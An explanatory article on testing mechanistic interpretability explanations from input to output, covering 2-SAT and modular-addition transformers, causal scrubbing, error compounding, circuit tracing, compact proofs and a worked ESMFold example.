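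For this interface, α2 counts a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5. The last component is then a logical OR, so the model outputs "satisfiable" if at least one of the 34 neurons is active. The two explanations had the following error bounds.

| What the explanation has to get right | Decision trees | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| The model's final answer | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

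The first row is strict, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error. Even so, the simple rules are clearly worse at describing the neurons, but they make less than a quarter as many errors about the final answer.

### Why the worse description predicts the answer better

The published list of rules shows how this can happen. The simple rules together cover all 32 assignments, so at least one rule applies, and the explanation answers "satisfiable", exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. This makes the simple explanation a perfect 2-SAT solver. The model is almost perfect, so their answers agree almost all the time, however well or badly the rules describe the neurons. The explanation would agree just as well with an equally accurate network that used a completely different algorithm.

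The decision trees follow the neurons more closely, but they miss some satisfiable formulas. For example, one formula requires x1 to be true, x2 and x4 to be false, and exactly one of x0 and x3 to be true, so only TTFFF and FTFTF satisfy it. Neuron 36 tests for TTFFF, with an exception if FTFTF also works, and neuron 150 tests for FTFTF, with an exception if TTFFF also works. Both exceptions apply, and no other tree covers either assignment. The explanation therefore wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. The real network can avoid this mistake because it adds up the activations of all its neurons, including those below the threshold of 0.5.

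Another comparison supports this. When the researchers applied the logical OR to the network's true list of active neurons, the error bound for the final answer was 0.0043. When they used the list from the simple rules, which is often wrong, the bound was 0.0029. Either errors in the simple rules sometimes corrected errors in the last step, or the network's own mistakes about the formula were harder to predict than the right answer. In either case, the rules are no better as a description of the neurons.

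The good results for the final answer also depend on how γ2 turns "active" back into a number. It sets each active neuron to 2, although α2 counts anything above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, the error bound for replacing the model up to the hidden neurons rose to 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the simple rules. In the real network, individual neurons don't consistently reach 2, so it may sometimes take several moderately active neurons together to produce the answer "satisfiable". A logical OR doesn't add up activations in this way, and the amplification compensates for that.

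Anyone who judged the two explanations only by the final answer would have chosen the simple rules. That choice might be reasonable if the aim were only to predict the model's answers. But if another component came after these neurons, its explanation would start from a wrong description of the input in almost a third of cases.

### How the second block helped explain the first

Before explaining the first block, Palumbo and colleagues looked at where the second block's attention goes and found that it concentrates on the second literal of each clause. They therefore needed to explain the first block's output only at these ten positions and at the colon, and could ignore the other 30 tokens.

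They also used the second block to decide how precise the first explanation had to be. The parser's bound of 0.0000374 treats "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause. If the order of the literals has to match as well, the bound rises to 0.849. The parser clearly fails this stricter test, but most clauses may still come out in the right order, because a single reversed clause makes the whole list count as wrong. The researchers accepted the looser test because the two orders are logically equivalent and the second block's attention treats them almost identically.

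Looking ahead to a later component is a sensible way to choose what to describe in an earlier one. A first block may write many things into its output, and a forward explanation that had to cover all of them might never end. But the choice depends on a preliminary view of the second block, which may be wrong. The error of about 4% after replacing the first block could come from information outside the clause list, since γ1 replaces the colon's true vector with an average. It could also come from the typical vectors, which ignore the effect of earlier clauses. To separate the two, a researcher could restore the colon's true vector and see how much of the error disappears.

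### Addition on a circle

The axioms can also test an explanation that someone else has published. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained a transformer with one block that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. In the version that Palumbo and colleagues tested, the explanation has three steps:

1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for five different values of w. Each w is 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
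2. The attention layer and the first part of the MLP combine the two numbers with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the rest of the model adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of w, and then chooses the c with the largest total. A cosine can't exceed 1, and all five reach 1 when c is the right answer.

The first component in this chain passes on only sines and cosines of a and b separately, so the second has to multiply them to get anything that depends on a + b. The original explanation divided the third step in two, but the model has no natural interface between the two parts, so Palumbo and colleagues tested them as one step.

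Nanda and colleagues had already presented evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, which concern single components. They hadn't tested the chain from the input onward, which Axioms 1 and 3 require. With linear maps for α and γ, the explanation passed with no errors on the test set, giving a bound of 0.000335.

That result depends on how the researchers compared the intermediate values. Sines and cosines are continuous, and the model's values never match the explanation's exactly, so without some kind of rounding the error bound for Axioms 1 and 2 is 1, the worst possible. At the first interface, rounding to three decimal places was enough. At the second, even rounding to one decimal place left the bound at 1, so the researchers instead counted two sets of values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that came after, in both the model and the explanation.

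This comparison ignores differences that never affect the answer, which makes the test of the second interface much weaker. The explanation can be wrong about the numbers there and still pass, as long as the model would reach the same answer from the explanation's numbers. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the network's method is compatible with the trigonometry, but poor evidence that it computes cos(w(a + b)) accurately. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the model's values don't represent the explanation's exactly.

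### Causal abstraction

Two older approaches test explanations by swapping internal values between inputs. In causal abstraction, the experimenter changes a value in the model, makes the corresponding change in the explanation, and checks whether the two still agree. Geiger and colleagues (2025) developed a general theory of causal abstraction that also covers activation patching, sparse autoencoders and several other methods.

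The usual test is an interchange intervention. For the 2-SAT network, an experimenter could run the first block on two formulas and copy the vector for the third clause from one run into the other. If the block is a parser, the model should respond as if someone had replaced the formula's third clause. The experimenter makes the same replacement in the explanation and checks whether the outputs match. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which they match.

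According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers using the early versions had to decide for themselves which parts of the model to match with which parts of the explanation. If they tested the wrong matches, they could miss a real structure. Working in forward order helps a little, because once researchers have explained one component, they have candidates for what the next one might use. In the 2-SAT network, for example, the obvious things to look for in the second block were functions of clauses.

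### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by swapping values inside the model that the explanation implies are interchangeable. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a component only checks whether a number is at least 3. The experimenter can then replace the component's value for the input 5 with its value for 8, but not with its value for 1. The method makes all such swaps throughout the model and measures its average performance, which should stay the same if the explanation is right. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

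| Test | What the experimenter changes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms 1 and 2 | Nothing | The model's internal values and the explanation's symbols |
| Axioms 3 and 4 | Replaces part of the model with the explanation | The model's answer before and after |
| Interchange interventions | Makes the same swap in the model and the explanation | The answers of the model and the explanation |
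| Causal scrubbing | Swaps values that should be equivalent | The model's average performance before and after |

Of the two maps described earlier, causal abstraction has only the abstraction map, and causal scrubbing has only something like the concretisation map. Palumbo and colleagues object that in practice both approaches check only outputs, and so don't directly test whether the explanation's steps correspond to the model's.

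Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right. They wrote 24 explanations of it, one for each possible order of the digits, and causal scrubbing ranked them sensibly. The true order had an error of 0, as did the order with the first two digits swapped, which changes none of the sums. The other orders had larger errors, which tended to grow with the number of steps they got wrong.

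### Different calculations with the same results

Another program took two positive numbers and checked whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. Scheurer and colleagues explained it as a check of whether x0 > x1. For positive numbers the two checks always give the same result, so the explanation passed causal scrubbing with an error of 0, although the program never compares x0 and x1 directly. Similarly, the explanation "this part of the model sorts a list" can pass the test whichever sorting algorithm the model uses.

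One of the method's creators replied in the comments that this is a problem of vague explanations. If an explanation splits a particular sorting algorithm into steps and matches each step to a part of the model, causal scrubbing can reject it when the model uses a different algorithm. The creator also regretted presenting the method as a test of explanations, and now preferred to say it produces a strong prediction from an explanation, which people can then compare with the facts.

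The reply works for sorting, but adding steps to an explanation doesn't always help. Palumbo and colleagues added two steps to the explanation of the comparison program to match the program's structure. Where the program computes 1/x0, this explanation has x0. It still passes causal scrubbing, because any two inputs with the same x0 also have the same 1/x0, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. Interchange interventions can't distinguish an explanation with x0 from one with 1/x0 either.

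1/x0 contains the same information as x0, but a researcher can treat one as a relabelling of the other only as long as the numbers stay positive. For x0 = −1 and x1 = 2, the program compares −1 with 0.5 and outputs yes, but according to the explanation it would compare −1 with 2 and output no. Two accounts that agree on all the test data can give different predictions for other inputs, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to predict.

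### Errors that cancel out

Causal scrubbing can also accept an explanation that gives the wrong outputs. Scheurer and colleagues used a task with two binary digits, where the right answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Their model returned the first digit, so it was right half the time. Their deliberately false explanation was that the model returned the second digit.

Under this explanation the first digit doesn't matter, so the method replaces it at random. The model's output becomes random too, but it is still right half the time. The model does better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average error stays at 0.5 and the explanation gets a perfect score. This is most likely to happen with models that perform badly, because they have more room to improve by accident.

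Comparing the outputs for each input separately would expose the mistake, and researchers at Redwood had started to look at individual inputs as well. But a commenter defended averages, arguing that an explanation of why a model performs well overall shouldn't be scored lower for leaving out random noise that has no effect on average performance. That is a good reason to use averages if only the average needs explaining. It isn't enough for an explanation in forward order, because the next component receives individual values rather than their average.

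Another suggestion in the comments was to search for the permitted swaps that do the most damage instead of choosing swaps at random, much as adversarial parameter decomposition does with subcomponents. Scheurer and colleagues thought this would avoid their main examples of cancellation but might give less information about how wrong an explanation is.

### Limiting what the translation can do

The four axioms can distinguish 1/x from x, but only if the researcher limits the abstraction map α. Suppose α has to be linear, so that it maps a value u to mu + c, and it should recover x from 1/x. To map 1 to 1 and 1/2 to 2, it needs m = −2 and c = 3, but then it maps 1/3 to about 2.33 instead of 3. A straight line can meet the curve 1/x in at most two points, so a linear α fails as soon as x takes three different values, and the explanation fails Axiom 1.

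If α can be any function, the researcher can choose α(u) = 1/u, and the wrong explanation passes every test. The translation then does part of the program's calculation. Palumbo and colleagues have no axiom against this, but they expect an analyst who wants the complexity to stay in the explanation to prefer the true account. Gauderis and colleagues cite a more general 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that a researcher can match any explanation with any model unless they assume that models represent properties linearly.

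Limiting the translation α also affects the choice of vocabulary. In the modular-addition network, each pair cos(wa) and sin(wa) places the number a on a circle, and no linear map turns points all the way round a circle into evenly spaced points on a line. Describing the pair as "the number a" would therefore fail with a linear α. Describing it as a cosine and a sine passes, and also gives the next component's explanation the quantities that component multiplies.

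## How errors build up along the chain

The explanation of the 2-SAT transformer had only three steps. A large language model can have dozens of layers, and small errors in the explanation of each layer may build up into a large error by the final output.

### A bound on the chained error

Suppose a model has n components, and the explanation of each one, starting from the model's true values, fails on at most a share ε of inputs. Now take an input on which none of the explanations fails. The first explanation describes the first interface correctly, so the second starts from a correct description. The second doesn't fail either, so the next description is also correct, and so on to the output. The whole chain can therefore go wrong only on inputs where at least one explanation fails. The share of such inputs can't exceed the sum of the separate failure rates, so

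Pr[the chain is wrong] ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = nε.

Palumbo and colleagues prove this bound, and a slightly lower one, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, for failures that are independent of each other. For 48 components, the two formulas give:

| Failure rate of each explanation | nε | If failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.91 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 2.4 is uninformative. To keep the bound below 5%, each of the 48 explanations has to be right on about 99.9% of inputs.

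Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If all 48 explanations fail on the same 1% of unusual inputs, the chain is wrong on at most that 1%. The chain's error rate reaches 48% only if the explanations fail on different inputs and no later step corrects the mistakes.

The bound also doesn't cover tests that replace parts of the model with the explanation and check the final answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above 0, and for some input the score is 0.5. Replacing the first component with its explanation lowers the score by 0.3, and so does replacing the second. Either replacement alone leaves the score at 0.2, so the answer stays "yes" and each explanation passes its own test. Making both replacements lowers the score to −0.1, which changes the answer. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound for replacement only by assuming that every component is invertible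 and that γ exactly undoes α. Few networks have only invertible components, since a ReLU can't be inverted.

### True values or chained values

The axiom of component equivalence corresponds to true-value testing, where each explanation starts from the model's own values. Prefix equivalence corresponds to chained testing, where each explanation starts from the previous explanation's output, so errors can build up as they did in MuZero's longer simulations.

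True-value testing shows which explanation is wrong, but not how much error the mistake causes further along. It also doesn't test later explanations on the mistaken descriptions that earlier ones produce. Chained testing does both, but a wrong description at the thirtieth interface may come from the explanation of the third component. A correct final answer can also hide wrong steps, as it did with the simple rules for the 2-SAT neurons.

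Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this by adding errors to their own explanation of the 2-SAT transformer. They gave each clause the parser produced a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. Each formula has ten clauses, so this affects about 9.6% of formulas. The error bounds changed as follows:

| What the explanation has to get right | Original | With random clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The list of clauses | 0.0000374 | 0.0942 |
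| The active neurons, from the true clauses | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| The active neurons, chained | 0.182 | 0.212 |
| The final answer, from the true neurons | 0.00433 | 0.00433 |
| The final answer, chained | 0.0128 | 0.0315 |

The true-value test results for the second and third components didn't change, because those tests bypass the damaged parser. But the chained error in the final answer more than doubled.

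Adding up the true-value errors would also have been misleading, because with the random clauses they come to about 0.28, almost nine times the chained error of 0.0315. The last component only checks whether any of the 34 neurons is active, so a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the output. Errors can therefore shrink along a chain as well as grow, and only a chained test can show which happens.

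### When descriptions are only approximately right

The nε bound treats each description as either right or wrong. If an explanation predicts vectors, it is nearly always slightly wrong, and what matters is whether later components enlarge the error. In a simplified chain, each explanation adds an error of size e, and each component multiplies the error it receives by g. After n components, the error is

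e(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹).

For g = 0.5, the total stays below 2e however long the chain is. With 48 components, it is 48e for g = 1 and more than 30,000e for g = 1.2. In a real component, g depends on the direction of the error. The unit that detects both edges, for example, doubles an error in the first number and is unaffected by one in the second.

### Replacing the MLPs of a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a chained test of this kind on an 18-layer language model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They replaced every MLP with the transcoder's imitation of it and left the attention layers unchanged. The transcoder received only the original model's activations during training, but in the replacement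 model it receives activations that its own earlier errors have distorted.

The largest version, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The researchers counted only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes the easiest tokens, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. However, the replacement model still uses the original attention layers, which the transcoder doesn't explain.

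The model has MLPs in 17 of its layers. If 17 independent steps each succeed 96% of the time, all of them succeed on about half of inputs. This comparison is loose because the transcoder's errors vary in size and aren't independent, but it shows how moderate errors at each layer could add up to this result. Using more features improved the match, and cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary ones trained separately for each layer.

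### Exact agreement on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. If y is the true output of an MLP and ŷ is the transcoder's imitation, they compute the error term

e = y − ŷ

for every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses for normalisation. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the corrected version a local replacement model and the uncorrected one a full replacement model.

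The local model gives exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence for the explanation. A transcoder that always gave zero would explain nothing, but the local model would still match the original exactly, because e would equal y everywhere.

In the attribution graph, the error terms are nodes alongside the prompt's tokens and the active features. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher who traces the output back to one has to stop there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features for refusal came from.

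Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. For one prompt, the two kinds of transcoder scored:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
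|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so the large difference in the replacement scores probably comes from path length. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%. If each step keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. Both results are close to the replacement scores, but part of the agreement may be coincidence because the figures come from different prompts.

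Shorter paths therefore build up less error, but the model may not use them. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

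Making a graph small enough to read adds more error. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

The scores also leave out the reasons for the attention patterns, because the local model holds the patterns fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" (1945) to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph attributes this answer to features on the tokens around "B" in the question. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because this step affects the answer through attention.

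### Changing a value and following the effect

The local model always matches the model it explains on the original prompt, so a useful test has to change something. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed in both models, altered activations, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

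The differences built up over the following layers. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, while its size could become completely wrong. The researchers suspect that fixing the normalisation factors is the cause, because the original model can rescale its activations after a change and the local model can't. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they were better at predicting the next token. Choosing a transcoder by its final answers could therefore favour one that is less accurate on the intermediate steps.

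The graphs were better at ranking individual effects. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This result supports using a graph to find promising connections and then checking them in the original model, but it gives much less support to detailed predictions that run through many layers.

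### Turning an explanation into a proof

All these tests depend on which inputs researchers try. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used explanations to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how researchers turn an explanation into a verifier, a program that computes, from the model's weights, the minimum accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy and a proof that is quick to check.

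Gross and colleagues studied small transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, whose task is to find the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 1 to 64. The most direct way to prove how accurate the model is would be to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works, and it soon becomes impossible for longer lists.

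Suppose the explanation is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A shorter proof could check how much more the head attends to each number than to each smaller one, which takes only 2,016 comparisons. But the proof must also allow for everything the explanation leaves out, such as small effects of a number's position in the list. Because the result must be certain, the proof assumes these effects do as much harm as possible, so the accuracy it guarantees may be well below the true accuracy.

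A researcher can shorten a proof about the model by treating more of the model as unexplained, which weakens the guarantee, or include more detail, which tightens the guarantee but lengthens the proof. A better explanation can make the proof shorter and the guarantee tighter. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the model does shorten proofs. They also found that the tightness of the guarantee can be used to measure how faithful the explanation is.

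The main obstacle was a problem called "compounding structureless errors". After a researcher has explained the main pattern in a matrix, small values are left over that follow no pattern anyone can describe briefly. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each shifts a score by 0.1 up or down. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 1. But if a proof can't include the direction of each shift, its bound must allow for a total of 10. When the result passes through another matrix with leftover values, the bound must allow for the worst case again.

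The method is therefore hardest to apply to models with many components, where it would be most useful. Even in these one-layer models, Gross and colleagues couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies. They suggest giving up certainty and looking for estimates that hold in typical cases.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, works on estimates of this kind. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of predicting a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. One way to do this is to describe the distribution of the inputs, calculate the distribution after the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output.

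If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Suppose the next layer adds two such outputs that are independent. The sum has a mean of about 0.80 and a variance of about 0.68. An estimator that keeps only the mean and variance would treat the sum as another bell curve, which would be negative about 17% of the time. The real sum is never negative, so the next layer's estimate starts from a slightly wrong description.

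Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reduce this error by keeping more numbers, called cumulants (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026). First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve. It is easy to calculate exactly how a matrix multiplication changes the cumulants, but the effect of the ReLU has to be approximated. The researchers choose the highest order, K, and each extra order multiplies the compute the basic method needs by roughly the network's width.

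The tests used networks with random weights, up to 256 neurons wide. The method used a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

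The error in the approximations builds up with depth here too. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

c(L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is now the width, and c depends only on K. If this is right, doubling the number of layers could multiply the error by 2ᴷ, or 16 for K = 4. Doubling the width would reduce it by the same factor, since a sum of many small contributions is closer to a bell curve than a sum of two.

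A small mistake in what each layer passes on can undo this advantage. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so a rough approximation of it does little harm. The variance of a single neuron, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink. Without two adjustments, one of which treats terms with a repeated neuron more carefully, the error no longer fell with width.

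The layer-by-layer method is especially good at estimating how often rare events happen. One test was to estimate how often an output passed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. For events that happen about once in 500,000 inputs, the method's relative error was below 30%. The same amount of arithmetic would have been enough to run only about 5,700 random inputs, too few to reliably estimate the frequency of such a rare event.

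This guarantee is weaker than one from a compact proof. The theory covers the average error over many random networks of fixed depth, not the error for a particular network, and its proofs assume polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. The savings are counted in arithmetic operations, and the current code is often slower than sampling.

The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the present method can't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice", updated at each step of training. It has also started a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but the contest is also about random networks.

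Even if the method worked for trained networks, it wouldn't necessarily give a person an explanation. ARC expects that a full description of a network could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. The method would still let someone explaining a model from input to output estimate how often rare values occur at an interface, including values too rare to appear in a test set.

### Finding the component at fault

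When a chained explanation gives a wrong answer, the researcher can compare it with the model at each interface, starting from the input. The step just before the first disagreement is the one that failed, because it received a correct description and produced a wrong one. By repeating this for many inputs, the researcher can count how often the first failure occurs at each component. In the damaged 2-SAT explanation, about 9% of formulas would already fail at the list of clauses, so the researcher would know to check the parser.

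The fault may lie in the translation instead. The map α that reads the ninth interface supplies both the expected output of the ninth component and the input to the explanation of the tenth. If α is wrong, both explanations can fail their true-value tests on the same inputs. A new probe, or a check by hand of what the disputed vectors respond to, can help show whether α or the explanations are wrong. If the descriptions all match but the model's answer changes when the explanation replaces a component, the likely cause is an error in γ or information that the description leaves out.

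With vectors, the error usually grows from layer to layer, with no clear first failure. To find the source, the researcher can restore the model's true values at one interface and let the rest of the replacement model run from there. If the final error disappears, its source is before that interface, and if it stays, there is a source after it. Restarting halfway along the remaining stretch each time narrows 48 components down to one in about six runs. This works only if a single component is responsible. If two small errors together change the answer, restoring either one will seem to fix it.

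In an attribution graph, the error nodes mark the unexplained parts. The software package *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each error node on the features and the output, so a researcher can rank the nodes. If a few nodes at one layer account for most of the error, a better transcoder for that layer might be enough. In the disguised malware request, the errors covered nearly all the relevant words, and repairing a single layer would probably not have helped.

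## A worked case: a protein-folding model explained part by part

ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It is well suited to being explained from input to output because it is a short chain of distinct modules, and people can read both its input and its output. No single team has explained all of it, but several groups have studied different parts, so we can try to combine their results in that order.

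A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds so that residues far apart in the sequence often end up side by side. Most of the experiments below involve two common shapes. An alpha helix is a coil, and a beta hairpin is two fairly straight neighboring strands that run in opposite directions, joined by a short loop.

### The three modules

ESMFold computes its prediction in three steps:

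1. A language model, ESM-2, turns the sequence into one vector per residue. Its training task was to fill in hidden amino acids, so it never received a structure.
2. A folding trunk of 48 blocks refines one vector of 1,024 numbers for each residue and one vector of 128 numbers for each pair of residues.
3. A structure module turns both sets of vectors into coordinates.

For a protein with 100 residues, the trunk has about 100,000 numbers for single residues and 1.28 million for pairs. At first, the pair vectors contain only information about where the residues are in the sequence. Each block updates the residue vectors and then the pair vectors. The pair vectors influence how strongly each residue attends to the others. In the other direction, the trunk updates the pair vector for residues i and j using

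uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ and uᵢ − vⱼ,

where uᵢ and vⱼ are linear functions of the two residue vectors, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. The product can represent a combination that neither residue has alone, such as one positive and one negative charge.

### Features of the language model

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small, 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They found groups of features for related structures, such as beta barrels and the binding sites of kinases (a family of enzymes), and used a language model to label features. Changing a feature at some residues changed ESM-2's predictions at others, so ESM-2 uses at least some of these features.

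ESMFold contains a much larger version, with 3 billion parameters. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) compared its features with 476 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain. For 233 of them, at least one feature had an F1 score above 0.5 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The small version had such features for at most 95 kinds.

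The true number may be higher, because Swiss-Prot leaves many residues unlabelled. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found this problem with probes on Boltz-1, another folding model. Of the residues that a probe marked as helices but Swiss-Prot did not, 90% were in helices according to predicted structures.

Parsan and colleagues also tested whether their features keep the information that the rest of ESMFold needs. They replaced the language model's last layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and removed all the other layers. On 17 test proteins, the average error was 3.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), compared with 3.1 for the full model and 15.1 without any input from the language model. They had excluded proteins that the full model predicts badly.

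One feature tracks how hydrophobic, or water-repelling, a residue is. When the researchers lowered it in the last layer but left the input sequence unchanged, the predicted structure of myoglobin had 31.5% more surface exposed to water. This is plausible because water-attracting residues tend to lie on the outside of a protein. Changing four randomly chosen features had little or no effect. But when the researchers raised the hydrophobicity feature, the exposed surface stayed nearly the same at moderate settings and grew by 16% at the highest one, rather than shrinking. The feature clearly influences the structure, but the label "hydrophobic" doesn't fully predict how, and the experiment covers only one protein.

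### What the trunk inherits and what it adds

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, studied the interface between the language model and the trunk. They scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same residues. The average score was 0.14 between language-model layers and trunk blocks, compared with 0.65 between trunk blocks. Even the last language-model layer and the first trunk block scored only 0.23.

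A low score doesn't necessarily mean the information is different, because stretching the space can also lower the score. So Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the language model's last layer, with and without features from the trunk. The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 for guessing).

| What the probe predicts | Language model | With trunk features | Gain |
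|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | 0.318 |
| Whether paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| Whether a residue binds metal | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.014 |
| Whether a residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.006 |
| Whether a residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Shuffled trunk features changed the scores by up to 0.010, so the last two gains are no larger than changes that arise by chance. In a forward explanation, researchers can therefore reuse many of the language model's names for residue properties, but they need new names for relations between residues.

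The trunk "adds" information about contacts only in the sense that it puts that information into a form a simple probe can read. On the first pass, everything the trunk receives about a particular protein comes from the protein's sequence and the language model, so information about contacts must already be there in some form. Earlier research did find that attention patterns in protein language models predict contacts.

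### Early blocks: from residues to pairs

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, used activation patching to find out which parts of the trunk determine whether a region becomes a helix or a hairpin. They copied vectors for a region of 15 to 20 residues from a donor protein with one shape into a target protein with the other, and checked whether the predicted structure had the donor's shape. In about 10,000 experiments, replacing both kinds of vector in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape about 40% of the time.

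They then took the roughly 4,000 successful cases and patched one block at a time. Patching residue vectors worked only in blocks 0 to 7, with a peak success rate of about 40% at block 0. Patching pair vectors started to work at around block 25 and peaked near block 35. Restricting the test to successful cases makes sense for locating a step, but the 40% applies only to those cases, so the best residue patch worked in only about 16% of all the original cases.

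To find out how the early patches take effect, Lu and colleagues tracked the pair vectors. After a residue patch at block 0, the target's pair vectors moved towards the donor's within about ten blocks. This didn't happen when they froze the step that carries information from residues to pairs. Switching off that step in the early blocks also prevented nearly all the hairpins, but switching it off only after block 12 had no effect. Switching off the pathway from pairs to residues in the early blocks made little difference. The residue vectors therefore seem to affect the shape mainly by changing the pair vectors early on.

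Among other things, they pass on information about electric charge, which can help hold the two strands of a hairpin together. Probes could barely detect charge in the pair vectors at block 0, but the probes' accuracy rose over the first 15 blocks. To test whether the trunk uses charge, Lu and colleagues shifted the residue vectors of one helix towards positive charge and those of its neighbour towards negative, along a direction that separates positive from negative residues. Some of these regions then folded into hairpins, mainly when the change was in the early blocks.

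A large change in any direction might disrupt a helix, so the controls matter. Giving both strands of a hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart, while opposite charges pulled helices closer together. In small proteins, the effect grew steadily with the size of the change before levelling off. Random damage is unlikely to produce this pattern. But charge may not be the most important signal. When Liu and colleagues traced pair features back to the residue vectors, the largest contributions came from hydrophobic residues and residues buried in the core.

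### Late blocks: distances between residues

Lu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the distance between two residues from their pair vector in the late blocks, and it explained about 90% of the variance (R² ≈ 0.9). Liu and colleagues repeated this on a different set of proteins and got an R² of only 0.67 at the last block. Both results support the idea that the pair vectors contain an approximate map of distances, but they differ on how complete it is.

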